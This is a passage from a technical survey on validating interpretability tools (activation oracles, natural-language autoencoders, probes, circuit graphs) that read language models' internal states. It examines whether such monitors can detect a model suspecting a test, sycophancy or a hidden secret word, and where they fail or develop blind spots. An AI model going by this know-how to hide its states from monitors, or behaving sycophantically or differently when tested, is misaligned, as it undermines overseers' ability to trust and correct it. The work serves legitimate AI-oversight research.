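- In some training examples the model had a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling it, say, to act like a pirate. The oracle saw only activations and answered questions about how the model would behave. Another model, which could read the instructions, supplied the correct answers.
- Seven existing classification datasets became yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment.
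- The oracle also had to predict the text just before or just after the position an activation came from. The text itself is the answer, so this kind of example needs no labelling and is available in almost any quantity.

In all three, the answer is known because it comes from the text or a label attached to it. The training therefore guarantees that answers match facts about the context, for questions of these kinds. Nobody could supply correct answers about what the model represented internally but did not state, so the oracle's answers about that depend on generalising from questions about pirates and sentiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as the shared limitation of methods that learn from question-and-answer pairs, and it is partly why they trained on reconstruction, which needs no answers. The drawback is that an NLA's training never checks whether a sentence is true, while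 an oracle's does, at least for sentences about the text.

Oracles appear to generalise far beyond their training. Anthropic trained them using only the original models, then tested them on versions that had gained a secret or a harmful tendency through further training. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks. In one task, the model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and the experimenters asked the oracle what the word was. More training data, and more varied data, improved oracles on all four base models Anthropic tried. However, these tasks have answers that someone can look up, so success on them does not show how well oracles generalise to questions without such answers.

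An oracle is a whole language model, so it may also report conclusions that it reached itself and the model did not. A probe that computes a weighted sum can do little reasoning, so if it finds a property, the activations probably already contained that property in nearly finished form. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations contain several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion. An oracle that reads those clues might draw the conclusion itself and attribute it to the model. In the invoice case, the activations at step 12 may well contain the round numbers and the invented company names. An oracle asked whether the model suspected a test could infer a test from these details and answer yes, even if the model never made that inference.

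## Testing a reading on problems whose answer is known

The most direct anchor is a task that determines what a correct reading would be. For example, to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), a model that uses the textbook formula divides the change in height, 14, by the change in width, 7, and answers 2. Whoever sets the problem knows these values before anyone reads an activation. The same is true of facts that an experimenter records, such as whether a prompt contained a hint.

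### Maths in a single pass

One group of researchers used this anchor on three publicly available NLAs, built for Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). They took about 900 easy competition problems, roughly 600 from American middle schools and 300 from Hungarian high schools, and had each model answer without writing any working, so any reasoning had to happen inside the network. The prompt included ten solved examples and stated each problem five times, which helped the models a little. The describer received a single activation, taken from the last position before the answer, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, but not the problem or the answer.

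Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on whether it revealed the model's output, the correct answer, the problem, the solution method, the intermediate values, a line of reasoning that led to the output, and any mistake that explained a wrong output. It used a five-point scale from "nothing there" to "clearly there, with no noise", and the researchers took the median of five gradings. The gradings agreed almost perfectly on whether the output appeared (Krippendorff's alpha 0.985) but much less on intermediate values (0.594) and mistakes (0.517), so the scores for those two are rough.

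Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems.

| What the description contains | Gemma, 45 correct | Gemma, 78 wrong | Llama, 45 correct | Llama, 78 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output, among other candidates or alone | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's output, singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the output | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
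| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The slope problem gave one of the best results. The description for Gemma contained the formula, the value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with a stray 1.5. Most descriptions were noisier, and those for Qwen2.5 were nearly useless. The researchers conclude that open NLAs can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" bring out the reasoning a model does in a single pass.

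The reconstructions were also poor. On activations from these problems, Qwen2.5's NLA did worse than always guessing the average activation. The researchers then varied one number in one problem, the price of a can of soup, and compared each NLA's reconstructions with the average activation over those variants. All three NLAs did worse than the average, so their FVE was below zero. Gemma's NLA picked up some of the difference between variants, but its reconstruction error was larger than that difference. A good reconstruction score on general text is therefore no evidence that an NLA can be trusted about the particular numbers in a calculation.

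Correct working in a description may also be the describer's own, since a describer, like an activation oracle, can recover a problem from the activation and solve it. Wrong answers are a better test, because a describer that solves the problem correctly won't reproduce the model's mistake. On the full set Gemma gave 763 wrong answers, and only two descriptions named a mistake that explained the answer with reasonable confidence. One of these problems was to find the smallest positive $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, since 65 and 63 are composite. Gemma answered 561, which is the smallest Carmichael number, and the description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes.

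Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone, so this apparent find is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma, prompted to invent descriptions from the problem and its output, mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from problem statements. The rebuilder usually recovered the activation less accurately from a single invented description than from the real one, but it did as well with the best of ten.

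An activation oracle for Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) wrote more fluently, which made its errors harder to spot. When given the activations over the problem text, it reliably wrote neat solutions with the right answer, apparently just as often when the model itself had got the problem badly wrong. In another set-up, without those activations, the model had correctly found that 128 students in teams of at most eight need 16 teams, but the oracle described dividing 32 by 8 to get 4. The graders gave this description the top mark for coherence.

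A low score can have causes other than a faulty instrument. When asked how many diagonals an octagon has, Gemma answered 20, and the description gave both the number and the formula $n(n-3)/2$. Gemma may have used the formula, or it may have memorised the number and recalled the formula without using it. Gemma also may not have computed the answer yet at the layer the NLA reads. In a tentative check with little data, simple probes at the last layer predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time, but at the NLA's layer they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. The answer key therefore shows the final answer and the values each method would produce, but not which method the model used or when.

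### What makes a task a fair test

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks to test whether a method can reveal more about a model's reasoning than reading the trace does. They say a task should be objective, nontrivial, tractable and free of confounders.

A task is objective if someone else could regenerate its labels and get roughly the same ones. Sampling is random, so one run gives unreliable labels. A model asked for a random number may write 37 on one run and 80 on the next, even if it picks low numbers more often. Ivanova and colleagues therefore run the model many times and base the label on the distribution of results. A task is nontrivial if a language model reading the trace does not already solve it on unfamiliar data. It is tractable if a perfect method could solve it, which nobody could guarantee for the single-pass maths problems.

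Confounders are features that correlate with the label but are not what the test is meant to measure. In one task, the prompt reports a Stanford professor's answer to a multiple-choice question, and the method must detect whether the model deferred to it. In an early version, the professor was sometimes wrong, and language models that read the trace scored an AUC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was correct. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) In the final version, the professor is always right, so checking correctness no longer helps. Another confounder is text inversion, in which a probe recovers hidden earlier text from later activations.

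Two of the tasks show how much work goes into a usable label. In the first, a method sees part of a trace by Qwen3-32B and must predict whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. This is not obvious from the text, because Qwen often rechecks its answer repeatedly. For each cut-off point in the test set, Ivanova and colleagues generated 50 continuations. They labelled the point "yes" if at least 45 of them stopped between tokens 20 and 60, and "no" if at least 45 went on past token 200. They discarded points that met neither criterion. They also balanced the labels within bands of similar length, because long traces are more likely to be near their end. Every cut-off comes just before the model states an answer, so the "no" cases also look like endings.

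Three kinds of probe reached an AUC above 0.90 on the maths puzzles even when their training data contained no mathematics. Under those conditions, GPT-5.2 did worse than chance when given the same partial traces, because it predicted a stop in roughly 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the prompt, when the true rate was 50%. A classifier that only counts words in the trace also beat every version of the GPT-5.2 monitor, so at least some of the signal was in the visible text and GPT-5.2 missed it. Outperforming one monitor that reads the trace is therefore weaker evidence for the value of activations than outperforming the best prediction possible from the text.

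In the second task, Qwen judges stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It judges each story 50 times with a neutral prompt and 50 times after the user states an opinion. The switch rate is how much more often Qwen agrees with that opinion when the user states it. A trace counts as sycophantic if its answer matches the user's opinion, the story's switch rate is above 30%, and Qwen gave that answer in fewer than 15% of neutral runs. A trace counts as non-sycophantic if the story's switch rate is below 5% and the trace gives Qwen's usual answer.

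These labels describe groups of runs, so they can be wrong about a single trace. Suppose the model gives a certain answer in 10% of neutral runs and in 50% of runs where the user suggests it. If the suggestion never turns the model away from that answer, about a fifth of the traces labelled sycophantic would have reached it anyway. Ivanova and colleagues adjust their scoring for this.

The score for this task is the share of positive cases caught multiplied by the share of negative cases correctly identified, so guessing gives 0.25. On new stories from the same forum, a linear probe scored 0.81 and GPT-5.2 with a few examples scored 0.83. When the task changed to judging whether comments were sarcastic, both fell to about chance. Part of the drop came from thresholds that no longer fit, since the ranking of cases held up better than the yes-or-no decisions. But a baseline that measures only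 how undecided the model is between answers at each sentence of the trace reached an AUC of 0.83 on the sarcasm data, competitive with the best methods, so a method that seems to detect sycophancy here may be detecting indecision.

No method was best on every task. Probes and word counts beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks, with large advantages in predicting when reasoning stops and when Gemma would use a fake command to delete itself. GPT-5.2 was better at telling whether a trace was unusually long for its prompt, probably because it can estimate what a typical trace looks like. The best probe for estimating the model's indecision partway through a trace explained 42% of the variance on familiar kinds of question, but on unfamiliar ones it did worse than always predicting the mean. Someone who wants to use a probe on invoices therefore needs test cases that resemble invoices.

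### Checking a step through its circuit

The tasks above concern whole traces or the next stretch of one. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to tell whether a single written step is correct from the computation behind it. They first replaced part of each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, a substitute trained to produce nearly the same output from a small number of active features. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, with at most 128 active at a time. Some features correspond to something a person can name, such as multiplication.

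At the last token of a step, an algorithm works backwards from the most likely next tokens and records which features and input tokens influenced them, and how strongly. The result is an attribution graph, in which the points are features and tokens and the connections are influences. Zhao and colleagues keep the part that accounts for most of the influence (80%, for example) and summarise it in a fixed list of numbers, including how many features remain, how active they are, which layers they sit in, how densely they are connected, and how certain the model's next-token prediction is. A standard classifier made of many small decision trees learns to predict from this list whether the step is correct.

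For Boolean and arithmetic expressions, the researchers labelled each step by having the model write out what remained of the expression and having a program check whether its value still equalled that of the original. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, also judged each step, and the researchers kept only the steps on which it agreed with the program. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the labels came from the judge alone. On about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, the judge matched the human consensus 84% of the time, though agreement beyond chance was only fair (Cohen's kappa 0.26, where 1 is perfect). Most disagreements were on steps that followed an earlier error, where it is unclear what "correct" means, so the final data stop at the first error in each trace.

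The table gives the AUC for spotting wrong steps. The last column shows the score of the best of nine simpler methods, which use the model's output probabilities or its activations.

| Tested on | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

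The graph-based classifier beats every alternative when it is trained and tested on the same kind of problem. When it is tested on a different kind, it does worse than the best simpler method, except when it is trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean expressions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of task leave different patterns. This limits the method as a general verifier, because anyone who wants to use it in a new domain must first label steps in that domain, and someone who can label them reliably may not need the graph.

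Even a score of 0.92 is less useful than it sounds, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps are wrong. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier also flags 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps it would catch 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms, so roughly 3% of its warnings would be right. Zhao and colleagues do not offer the method as a practical verifier, since it takes too much computing. The experiment does show that errors can be detected from the model's computation, but it does not compare the classifier with a baseline that reads the written step. For a step like "15 + 7 = 22", a calculator would be a better check.

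### A readout against matched text

*Beyond the Trace* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) studies a text baseline using mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. It merges the J-lens's thousands of word directions into 64, with names such as "caution" and "constraint". Averaging each direction's reading over a whole trace gives 64 numbers per trace.

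The comparison method uses only the text of the trace, counting how often each of the 3,000 most common tokens occurs and rescaling the counts. Both methods feed their numbers to the same kind of classifier, which is trained on some problems and tested on others. Neither method uses word order, so neither has an advantage in how it summarises the trace. The problems are 120 questions from four mathematics competitions, with 64 attempts per question at each of three settings for how long the model reasons. An attempt counts as a success if the model finishes by itself and gives the correct answer. The metric is a within-problem AUC, which measures how often the method ranks a successful attempt above an unsuccessful attempt at the same problem.

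| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning effort | J-lens readout | Matched text |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.794 | 0.585 |
| Medium | 0.761 | 0.613 |
| High | 0.865 | 0.722 |

The readout is clearly better than word counts at telling good attempts from bad ones, but this doesn't show that the information is missing from the text, because word counts don't measure whether an argument holds together. A reader who follows the argument might match the readout or beat it. Chen and colleagues leave text baselines that use word order to future work.

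On gpt-oss-120b, adding the readout to the text features improved on text alone by at most 0.004, which is within the margin of error. This is puzzling because the readout alone scores 0.794, and a well-fitted combination should score at least about that much. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the 3,000 text features swamping the 64 readings. That may be right, but on the smaller gpt-oss-20b the combination worked with just as many text features, raising the score from 0.584 to 0.718 at low effort. For the larger model, the readout is the stronger method by itself, but it is still unclear how much it adds to the text.

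The definition of success matters too. At high effort, 18% of the larger model's attempts hit the length limit, and the readout is very good at recognising them. Some of the 0.865 must therefore come from spotting attempts that never finished. On the smaller model at high effort, the readout's gain over text was no longer clearly above zero when the researchers scored only finished answers. (At low and medium effort it remained.)

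The gap is also weak evidence that the 64 names are accurate. In a control, Chen and colleagues replaced their named directions with the 64 unnamed directions along which the same activations vary most. The unnamed directions were at least as good for choosing among attempts, with differences within the margin of error. So the activations carry information about whether an attempt succeeds, but choosing well among attempts does not confirm that the "caution" direction measures caution.

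### Predicting the outcome and verifying the step

A score for whether an attempt will succeed is easily mistaken for a check on its reasoning. Consider the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), which Llama got wrong in the circuit study. It first wrote 5 + 9 = 14, which is valid, and then multiplied 7 by 14 too early and ended at 105 instead of 147. A perfect predictor of outcomes would give this attempt a low score from the beginning, including at the valid first step. The reverse can happen too. A model that simplifies "True or (False and True)" to "True or True" has made an error, but its final answer, True, is right. A perfect predictor would approve, and a verifier should object. (The program that Zhao and colleagues used to check steps would also let this one through, since the value of the expression does not change. That is one reason they required the judge to agree.)

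Chen and colleagues report that their readout predicts whether an attempt will succeed only after the model has committed to an answer. A single score for a whole trace also cannot show which step went wrong. Such a score can still be useful without anyone verifying individual steps. In replayed runs of gpt-oss-20b at high effort, using a related score, updated every 256 tokens, to decide when to abandon an attempt and start again raised accuracy by 1.3 to 5.9 points over a control that swapped the scores between attempts at the same problem.

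The circuit method comes closer to verification, because its labels apply to individual steps. But its classifier learns patterns that usually accompany errors, and some of those patterns appear before the error does. When the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the next one, the AUC on arithmetic was still 0.86. A warning at that point is a forecast, because there is no step yet to verify. Someone still has to check the finished step against the rules of arithmetic to establish that it is valid.

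### Where the answer key stops

In the invoice case, an answer key covers the two totals at step 12, which are computed, and whether the task was a test, which is recorded. There is no such record of why the model did something, although a label can be mistaken for one.

Ivanova and colleagues describe their user-preference task as telling whether the model truly believes what the user said or is being sycophantic. The label records only that the model's answers shift when the user states an opinion. A model would get that label if it deferred to please the user, if it treated the user's opinion as evidence, or if it was undecided and any small consideration could sway it. A probe could therefore match every label without distinguishing between these cases.

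## Checking that a reading does not come from the text or the instrument

A reading can be correct without coming from the model's internal state. Suppose an activation oracle reports that the model in the invoice case suspects it is being tested, and the model does suspect this. The oracle may still have inferred it from the details of the task, in which case it would have given the same answer about a model that suspected nothing. Checking the reading against an answer key won't reveal the problem, because the answer is correct. A researcher has to remove the possible sources of the answer one at a time and see whether the reading changes.

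### Nearby text

Any method that reads activations can fall into text inversion, which means reconstructing nearby words and answering from those, but activation oracles are trained extensively on the reconstruction step. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) point out in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples ask for words just before or after a position. If a trace mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have only recovered the phrase and given an answer that anyone reading the trace could have given.

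The simplest control is to give a language model the text without the activations. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 points where Qwen3-32B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, usually with "Wait", and where the reason wasn't obvious from the text. They asked the oracle what the model was unsure about. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% were left.

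A second control keeps the tokens the same and changes what came before them. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with a fact missing, such as a swimming pool described by its floor area instead of its length and width. They forced the model to write the same neutral phrases in both versions, such as "That means we only need to", and read the activations at 54 of these phrases. The oracle reported missing information in 59% of cases when the problem was complete and in 57% when it wasn't, and it gave the same answer in both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases. Its answers seem to have come from the tokens. But the activations at those phrases may not have differed in the relevant way, and checking that would take another method, such as a probe.

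An oracle whose answer does change may still be reconstructing the text from the activations. In one trace, the model checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity and then wrote "Wait". The researchers rewrote the check to use only the last digit but didn't change the tokens whose activations they were reading. The oracle's answer correctly moved from algebraic identities to digits, but "units digit" appeared just before those tokens, and activations carry information about earlier words. Across 15 such edits, the oracle updated correctly eight times, and all eight of those answers repeated a keyword from just before the tokens being read.

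### Words that never appear in the text

Secret-word tests avoid most of this problem. A model is trained to hint at a word but never write it, and an oracle has to name the word from the model's activations. The model's prompt, such as "Hint me", doesn't contain the word, so an oracle that only reconstructs the prompt will give a wrong answer. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech tested four oracles on 20 such words. Without activations, an oracle would get the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. The four oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time.

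Torrielli and colleagues took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. If activations come from the model's reply, the reply may contain a clue, and an oracle could reconstruct the clue and work out the word from it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva prevented this by forcing every model to give the same neutral replies, such as "I understand." They report that an oracle still recovered the words well from models trained to give hints.

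Success on this test shows that the word left a trace in the activations, but not that the model had it in mind. Bersia and Gaintseva could tell the fine-tuned models apart with a probe even while the models answered questions like "What is 15 times 27?" Such a constant trace may also be unusually easy to read. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model's activations very slightly towards the concept of a pirate, the oracle detected it before the text showed any change. A suspicion that arises briefly at step 12 of an invoice task is probably harder to detect.

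Secret words are one of eleven evaluations in AObench, a test suite that Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, released for activation oracles. The evaluations cover four kinds of ability:

- using the activations: giving different answers for identical tokens from different contexts, naming a secret word, and answering questions about a hidden system prompt;
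- anticipating the model: predicting the numbers in an arithmetic problem, the answer the model would give if someone interrupted it, and whether it is about to revise its reasoning;
- detecting problems: recognising sycophancy, and finding a gap in a question that the model has overlooked;
- giving usable answers: being specific, inventing no details, and getting the subject right.

The last group addresses failures that Jakkli and colleagues had described. In one of their samples, almost half the answers were too generic to be wrong, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations." On a problem about melting ice cubes, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

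Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, mainly by using questions about the rest of a trace that are hard to answer from the text so far. This and other changes raised the average score, adjusted for chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. It is less clear how much of the score depends on activations. Early in the project, they trained a model that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well. They report this only in a footnote and say they are too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. If the result is correct, oracles would still help locate information inside a model, but they would be no more useful than the text for monitoring one.

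The two groups also disagree about sycophancy. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles tend to answer "no" to everything, which gave an accuracy of 0.50 on their task. The relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" gave an AUC of 0.83. They think the tendency to answer "no" largely explains Jakkli and colleagues' poor results. But Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC, and it was only 0.60 even when the oracle had the model's whole reply. That test used just 20 prompts, so the gap may partly be noise.

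### What the instrument already knows

An oracle can also answer from knowledge in its own weights. Jakkli and colleagues tested oracles on Qwen models that give false answers about topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The oracles were fine-tuned copies of Qwen and had learned the same facts. Their answers were comparable or better without activations, so a correct answer was no evidence that the oracle had read the activations.

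One control is to run the instrument without activations, but the oracle was rarely if ever trained on empty placeholders, so a drop in accuracy may only reflect the unfamiliar input. Using activations from a different context, which Bauer and colleagues call the swap test, avoids this problem because each one is a normal input from another case. Shuffling activations among all the test cases extends this test to a whole dataset. If the oracle scores as well with the wrong activations as with the right ones, its answers don't come from the activations. If the score falls, the activations matter, but the oracle may still be using them only to reconstruct text.

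Sometimes the failure is visible without a formal control. Jakkli and colleagues prompted an oracle for the number a model was about to write in answer to each of several arithmetic problems. The oracle output 10 for problems whose answers were −8,369, 138, 909 and 2,408.

The question put to an oracle can also supply the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording questions shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction, so they give more weight to what an NLA mentions unprompted. If an oracle is asked whether the model suspects a test, the question already contains the word "test", whereas an NLA has to produce the word without being given it.

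However, an NLA's description of what a model is thinking may partly reflect another model's assumptions about what models think. The summaries for the NLA's warm start came from a prompt that asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where a text breaks off. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases.

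### Invented details

To study false statements in NLA descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split each description into claims checkable against the text, and to judge how specific each claim was and whether it was true. For a passage about Korean historical records, one claim about the theme was that the text concerned records of the Joseon dynasty. A more specific claim was that it mentioned a man named Jungjong, and the most specific claims included supposed quotations.

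Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. Even the false claims were usually related to the passage. One description, for example, named a particular chronicle of the dynasty, but the passage did not mention that chronicle. False claims were common, and further training did not noticeably change how often they occurred.

The researchers ran the NLA at each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final description. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. In practice, the researchers read descriptions for their themes and trust a detail more when it appears at several positions.

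This rule is sensible for claims about the text, but all the evidence for it comes from such claims, because those are the ones Haiku could check. Descriptions at neighbouring tokens come from the same describer and from activations that share most of their context, so a bias in the describer would recur too. The rule may also discard real but brief states. If "the model suspects a test" appears at eight of ten positions in the invoice task, it is a better candidate for further checking, but nobody has measured how often such repeated claims about a model's thinking are true.

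### Blind spots learned in training

The failures described so far produce readings that the activations don't support. An instrument can also miss something that is in the activations, and training it on the model under study can make this worse.

Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They trained some copies to give hints and others to refuse, and mixed ordinary conversations into the training data for half of the copies. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, using the same questions and training method every time, and one more on the original model's activations. One might expect the oracle trained on the "leaf" model to read that model best.

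On copies trained only to give hints, oracles did worst when they had been trained on a model hiding the same word. They named the word exactly in 35% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 94% for the oracle trained on the original model. Counting close guesses, such as "tree" for "leaf", the figures were 51%, 86% and 99%. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

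A test on a model hiding both "leaf" and "moon" showed that the blind spot is in the oracle. When the model gave hints, each oracle assigned its own word a lower probability than the other oracle did. The leaf oracle assigned "leaf" a probability of 0.011, compared with 0.069 for the moon oracle. The moon oracle assigned "moon" a probability of 0.143, compared with 0.239 for the leaf oracle.

The missing word was still in the activations. A probe identified the word a model was hiding, with accuracy above 0.99 in 14 of 15 combinations of layer and prompt type and 0.983 in the other. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because activations from the same fine-tuned copies appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe could have learned to recognise the copy instead of the word. Probes also transferred between differently trained copies, which partly answers this objection. The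 94% from the original model's oracle is more convincing, because the oracle read the same kind of activations and named the word in English.

The hidden word seems to get lost inside the oracles before it reaches the output. The researchers took activations from models hiding each of the five words, recorded after requests for a hint, and gave them to the leaf oracle. A probe on a late layer of the oracle identified the hidden word 93% of the time across these models, compared with 20% for guessing. But when they applied the oracle's own output step to that layer, using activations from the "leaf" model trained to give hints, the median rank of "leaf" was 8,788, compared with 3 in the oracle trained on the original model.

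The researchers then removed only the changes that oracle training had made to layers 18 to 23. The probability of the missing word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3, depending on the word. For "leaf" it went from 0.14 to about 0.29. This repair is partial, was measured on 20 hints per word, and is more useful for locating the fault than for correcting it. Comparing the oracle with one trained on another model is a more practical control.

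The cause of the blind spot is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that the trace of "leaf" was present in every activation the leaf oracle was trained on, whatever the correct answer was, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, an oracle trained on the original model could also have blind spots for anything constantly present in that model. An auditor may not have a version of the model without the trait, in which case an oracle's failure to report the trait would be poor evidence that it is absent.

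### How much confidence an answer deserves

An oracle's output gives little indication of its blind spots. In one comparison, the leaf oracle gave its top guess a probability of 0.86 and "leaf" only 0.28. An oracle's users need a confidence score that falls when the answer is likely to be wrong.

A score is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into ten bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with the share of correct answers:

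$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $N$ is the total. If every answer had 80% confidence and half were correct, the error would be 30%. A method can get a low error by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence, even though this doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also report an AUC, which measures how well the confidence separates the two.

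They compared five methods on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The first uses the probability of the answer's tokens. The second asks the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and uses the share of the most common answer. The third asks the oracle for its confidence as a number, and the fourth compares the probabilities of five confidence labels from "very low" to "very high". The fifth scores all 20 candidate words and picks the most probable.

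| Method | Error, Qwen3-8B | Error, Qwen3.6-27B | Error, Gemma-2-9B | Error, Gemma-3-27B | AUC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 25.5% | 13.1% | 3.7% | 15.1% | 0.84 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 5.7% | 14.7% | 17.7% | 13.4% | 0.83 |
| Stated number | 58.2% | 75.3% | 78.3% | 56.2% | 0.52 |
| Probability of "very high" | 42.5% | 6.9% | 18.1% | 8.8% | 0.81 |
| Choice among 20 words | 7.8% | 8.0% | 9.0% | 13.1% | 0.94 |

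On Qwen3-8B, agreement between samples is far better calibrated than the answer's probability, but on Gemma-2-9B the answer's probability is better calibrated. The sampling used a standard level of randomness, and adjusting that level with five known words improves the result. The number an oracle states is useless on all four models, and on Qwen3.6-27B it was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

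Having each oracle choose among the candidates also raised its accuracy, from 41% to 65% on Qwen3-8B. When an oracle answers freely, generic words such as "secret" and "password" compete with the right one. The forced choice found the right word in a third to a half of the cases where the free answer was wrong and named none of the candidates. However, the auditor has to know the candidates beforehand.

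Agreement between samples can also be used to filter answers. On a secret-word task where single answers were right 46.6% of the time, Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were correct.

Agreement works as a measure of confidence here only because the researchers knew the secret words and could check how often the answer was correct when there was agreement. Nobody has an equivalent list of suspicions, and a score calibrated on secret words may be very inaccurate when applied to suspicions.

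### Whether models read themselves best

Oracles and NLAs usually start as copies of the model they read, on the assumption that a model is well placed to interpret its own activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training several models to explain Llama 3.1 8B. The explainers described features, which are directions in the activations found by a separate network (a sparse autoencoder), ideally one for each concept. To score a description, the researchers had another model use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each word of a text, then correlated the predictions with the real responses. They also tested the explainers on whole activations, which they had not been trained on. The table gives correlations multiplied by 100.

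| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (copy of the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, conversion not trained beforehand | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, conversion trained beforehand | 45.2 | 33.8 |

The target's own copy does better than Qwen and at least as well as a 70B model nearly nine times its size. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, does just as well as the copy. The 70B model needs a conversion step because its activations have a different length. Training that step beforehand to match the two models' activations closes the gap with the copy on features and much of the gap on whole activations. The copy's advantage therefore seems to come largely from having activations similar to the target's, as the target's relatives also do.

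In a second task, the explainers predicted what would happen to the target's output if an experimenter replaced one of its activations. When Qwen3-8B was the target, Qwen got 64.0% of cases exactly right and Llama got 54.1%. When Llama was the target, Llama got 48.6% and Qwen got 41.7%. Versions trained without seeing the replacement activation still scored 59.9% for Qwen and 45.2% for Llama on themselves, and both beat the other model even when it had the activation. Most of the advantage on this task therefore doesn't come from reading the activation. A copy of the target presumably does well because it tends to respond to the text as the target does.

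The third task gave a mixed result. The explainers predicted whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. Qwen was right about itself 62.7% of the time and about Llama 33.1% of the time, while Llama was right about itself 18.2% of the time. Li and colleagues stress that each model explained itself better than it explained the other, but Qwen also explained Llama better than Llama explained itself.

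These scores measure agreement with other interpretability methods. The reference descriptions of features, for instance, were produced by automated labelling and scored 43.3 on the correlation test, below the trained copy's 45.1. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that a judge had marked as completely unlike the reference, they attributed the mismatch to the explainer in only 27% of cases. Most of the others were due to faulty reference labels, inconsistent judging, or features that were rarely active. The replacement and hint tasks have a more reliable reference, since anyone can rerun the target model and see whether its answer changes.

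## Changing the internal state to test what a reading means

A researcher can also check a reading by changing an activation while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. If someone adds a vector at step 12 of the invoice task, they know which vector they added, where they added it and how strongly. They know this without relying on an instrument, so they can use it to check one. If an instrument gives the same reading with and without the vector, it has missed a real change. However, knowing which vector was added doesn't show what it means to the model, and most disputes about interventions are about that meaning.

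### Adding, removing and swapping

Adding a vector $v$ to an activation $h$, also called steering, replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Removing a vector, or ablation, subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

A swap exchanges the amounts of two vectors and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Gurnee and colleagues put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute

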